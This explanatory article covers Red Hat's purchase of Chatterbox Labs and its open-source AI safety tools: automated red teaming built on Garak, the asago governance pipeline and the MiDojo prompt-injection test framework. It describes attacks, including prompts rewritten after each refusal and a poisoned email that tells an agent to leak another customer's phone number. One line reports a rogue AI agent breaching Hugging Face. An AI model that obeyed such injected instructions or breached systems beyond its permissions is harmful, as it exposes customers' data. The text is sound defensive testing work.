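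Red Hat said that companies moving from AI experiments to everyday use needed to monitor their models for bias, toxic output and security weaknesses. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a more specific reason, which was that AIMI could help protect agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Red Hat had added MCP support to its own products a few weeks earlier.

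Chatterbox Labs had fewer than 25 employees, according to sources who spoke to FOSS Force. Chowdhry (2025) reported in *Red Hat Buys Chatterbox Labs To Add AI Safety Testing And Guardrails* that the purchase price was undisclosed.

In Red Hat's announcement, Battersby argued that "we cannot allow safety to become a proprietary black box". Chatterbox Labs had been selling proprietary software. He presented the company's sale as a way to bring its safety measurements to the open source community, so that businesses could check a model without depending on one supplier. Red Hat said it planned to make the technology open source "over time", but did not say when or which parts it would release.

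Battersby and Coleman changed their LinkedIn profiles that month to show they had joined Red Hat. Red Hat describes Battersby's job as building open source AI safety tools but does not say whether he manages anyone. His title is AI safety and model evaluation architect, which the company was using by August 2026, and he was still writing for its blog at the end of October.

### What happened to the Chatterbox software

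Part of the software reached Red Hat's customers in May 2026, in version 3.4 of Red Hat AI. Techzine reported from the company's annual conference that the new automated red teaming came from Chatterbox Labs and used Garak, an open source scanner from NVIDIA. Garak sends many attacks to a language model and checks whether they worked.

Red Hat calls its own addition a "custom testing harness" that tries increasingly complex ways to get past a model's defences. AIMI had worked similarly, modifying a prompt after each refusal. Red Hat released the harness as a technology preview, its label for features that customers can try but that it does not fully support in production.

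The code behind it is public. According to an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker for planned work, the "Chatterbox security testing logic" is in a modified copy of Garak that belongs to TrustyAI, an open source project for testing and monitoring AI models. This is the clearest evidence that Red Hat has begun to keep its promise.

For the May conference, the engineers planned to offer Garak with the Chatterbox additions only as part of a larger automated pipeline. After that, they wanted to offer it as a separate package too, so that a security team could test a model before connecting it to anything else. The entry marks the separate package as unresolved.

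Red Hat does not appear to have released the rest of AIMI, including its fairness and robustness tests for predictive models. Red Hat AI also does not appear to use the Chatterbox guardrails. It relies on NeMo Guardrails, another open source NVIDIA project, to filter the output of models in use.

In September 2026, Red Hat announced version 3.5, which made EvalHub generally available and added Garak safety scores to models in the company's catalogue. EvalHub runs tests from several evaluation tools. Garak existed before the acquisition, so a Garak score does not necessarily involve anything from Chatterbox Labs.

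### From a written policy to a tested agent

Battersby's most visible work at Red Hat is asago (AI Safety And Governance Orchestration), an open source project the company announced on 4 August 2026. He explained it in a company post with Alessandro Beltramo, a Red Hat engineer who works on AI safety.

They started from what a large organisation has to do before it can use a new agent. Somebody writes a policy, often with laws such as the EU AI Act in mind. Somebody has to read it, list the risks and work out which apply to this agent. Engineers build tests, run them, fix what fails and test again. Doing this by hand is slow and leaves disconnected records, so the organisation struggles to show an auditor what its people did.

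The plan is for asago to automate and record this sequence. Battersby and Beltramo wanted to connect existing safety tools and write new ones only where something was missing.

In an invented example of the process, an energy company wants to use a customer service agent that can look up accounts, read incoming emails and send replies. Its AI policy includes the clause "A customer service agent must not disclose personal data."

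The policy mapper, asago's first component, reads the policy and matches its requirements to the IBM Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. The energy company's clause might match entries on revealing personal information in a reply, personal data in a model's training material, and people's legal rights over their data. The mapper then produces a "risk card" that lists every risk the policy touches on, whether or not it matters for this agent.

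The company then has to narrow the list. It bought its model from a supplier, so it cannot change the training material, and its lawyers have to handle the legal rights. That leaves the risk that the agent will reveal personal information in a reply, which a program can test for.

Next, the scenario generator produces situations in which this agent might break the rule, based on what the agent can do. In one, a man who claims to be a customer's husband asks for her new address. In another, an attacker sends an email that looks like a complaint but tells the agent to reply with another customer's phone number.

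The clause is too vague for this purpose. Taken literally, it would stop the agent from confirming a customer's own address to her, which is part of its job. A language model would probably interpret the clause as covering only other people's data, but the clause doesn't specify whether the agent may tell a landlord which tenant pays the bill, so somebody at the company has to decide.

Once the scenarios are ready, asago turns them into files that existing red teaming tools can run, creates artificial customer records to go with them, and starts the tests through EvalHub. A "recommender" uses the failures to propose a fix. In the early versions this would be a guardrail, which in this example might block every reply containing an address or phone number. The fix comes in a form the company can deploy on its servers, and the tests run again.

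| Invented test, 200 attempts each | Successes before the guardrail | Successes after it |
|---|---|---|
| False husband gets the customer's address | 4 | 0 |
| Email gets another customer's phone number | 36 | 5 |
| Customer gets her own address | 194 | 12 |

The guardrail stops most of the leaks, but it also stops the agent from helping customers. The company would therefore repeat the loop, perhaps with a guardrail that compares the reply with the logged-in customer's account. After the company approves the agent, an auditor should be able to trace the guardrail back through the tests to the clause in the policy. Red Hat wants asago to keep such a trail for every control.

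A complete trail would not prove that the tests covered every risk. If the policy mapper misses a risk, nobody generates a scenario for it and no test fails, so the records look as tidy as they would for a safe agent.

Retesting a guardrail with the same attacks the recommender designed it to stop also has a weakness, because the guardrail may block those attacks and little else. Amazon tried to avoid this problem with Nova 2 by keeping AIMI's prompts away from the people training the model. Battersby and Beltramo do not mention a similar separation in asago, though they describe its design as initial and say it will change.

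### What existed at launch

In August 2026, people could try the policy mapping code, which came with examples, and a separate framework for testing agents called MiDojo. The rest was still planned, including the scenario generator, the recommender and the automatic deployment of fixes. Red Hat said the project was in its "formation phase". It chose the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including in commercial products.

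Red Hat nevertheless advertised asago as "cutting deployment time from months to days". AI News (2026) pointed out that nobody had tested the project in production and that the announcement included no customer example or benchmark to support the figure. So much of the software was still unwritten that the claim could only be a target.

Red Hat's partners at launch were IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the browser company Brave Software, Alquimia AI, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, North Carolina State University, Interdisciplinary Transformation University Austria, the EvalEval coalition and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Battersby called asago "a true collaborative, open source endeavour" and asked for members from other parts of the world, since the first ones came from the United States and Europe.

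He and Beltramo also wrote that the best outcome for AI safety is "one that no single company controls". But the initial design depends heavily on one corporate group, because IBM supplies the catalogue of risks and its subsidiary Red Hat supplies EvalHub and MiDojo. AI News noted that Red Hat had not explained how the members would settle disagreements over the mapping of risks. Those disagreements could matter because the mapping determines what asago tests.

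### MiDojo

MiDojo is a framework for testing how well an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a prompt or hides them in material the agent reads, like the false complaint sent to the energy company. Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues presented it in the paper *MiDojo* at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. Battersby is the fourth of the paper's six authors, all from Red Hat.

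MiDojo borrows several ideas from AgentDojo, an earlier framework that tests agents in a simulated environment. Red Hat (2026) argued that a developer who rebuilds an agent's surroundings inside a simulation ends up testing a copy of the agent. MiDojo leaves the agent unchanged and puts fake tools between it and the real ones. For example, when the energy company's agent requests new emails, a fake tool can fetch the real inbox and add one poisoned message. It can also return invented emails or record what the agent tries to do next.

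MiDojo goes further than the test for agents Chatterbox Labs released in October 2025, which covered only the model's own defences. It tests the model together with its tools and data, so it can reveal a weakness that appears only when they are connected. But the older test never carried out a harmful action. With MiDojo, the tester chooses which requests reach real systems, and could carelessly let an email go to a real customer.

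Each test pairs a legitimate task with an attack and gives the agent separate scores for security (whether it resisted the attack) and utility (whether it finished the task). The energy company's crude guardrail would score well on security and badly on utility. Red Hat lets the customer decide how to balance the two, since in some high-risk settings an agent that often refuses may be better than one that occasionally leaks.

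MiDojo also checks that the agent encountered the attack, because an agent that ignored its inbox would otherwise look secure. Suppose that over 100 runs, the agent never opens the poisoned email in 40 runs and obeys it in 6. Dividing by all 100 runs gives an attack success rate of 6 per cent. MiDojo marks the 40 runs as not applicable, so the rate is 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent.

The attacks come from a library organised around a list of threats to agents published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a software security non-profit. Users can add attacks from other collections, including Garak. When Red Hat described MiDojo on 10 August 2026, the code was already public, but the developer preview in Red Hat AI was still to come. The DEF CON poster's abstract describes the method but gives no results for any particular agent.

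### Reception and later work

In IT Brew's *Red Hat launches 'asago' open-source community*, Battersby said that good safety tools already existed and that the task now was to make them accessible to more businesses. Grace Trinidad, who researches AI security at the analyst firm IDC, said in the same article that nobody could yet call any of the new frameworks superior or assume that one would suit everyone. Mike Toole of the security company Blumira expected more joint projects like asago and thought that some would succeed and others would stop.

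Trinidad attributed the rush of such projects partly to a rogue OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Red Hat and NVIDIA also belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance, another industry group that launched after the breach. Red Hat said asago built on their work there.

No independent test of asago seems to have appeared since the launch, and there is no sign of a finished release. Battersby has continued to work on connecting written policies to running systems. *AI agent security with policy-driven access control* (Battersby, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, addresses agents that have access to more data than they need. In the energy company's case, access control could limit the agent to the account of the customer it is serving. The agent would then be unable to look up another customer's phone number, even in response to a hidden instruction.
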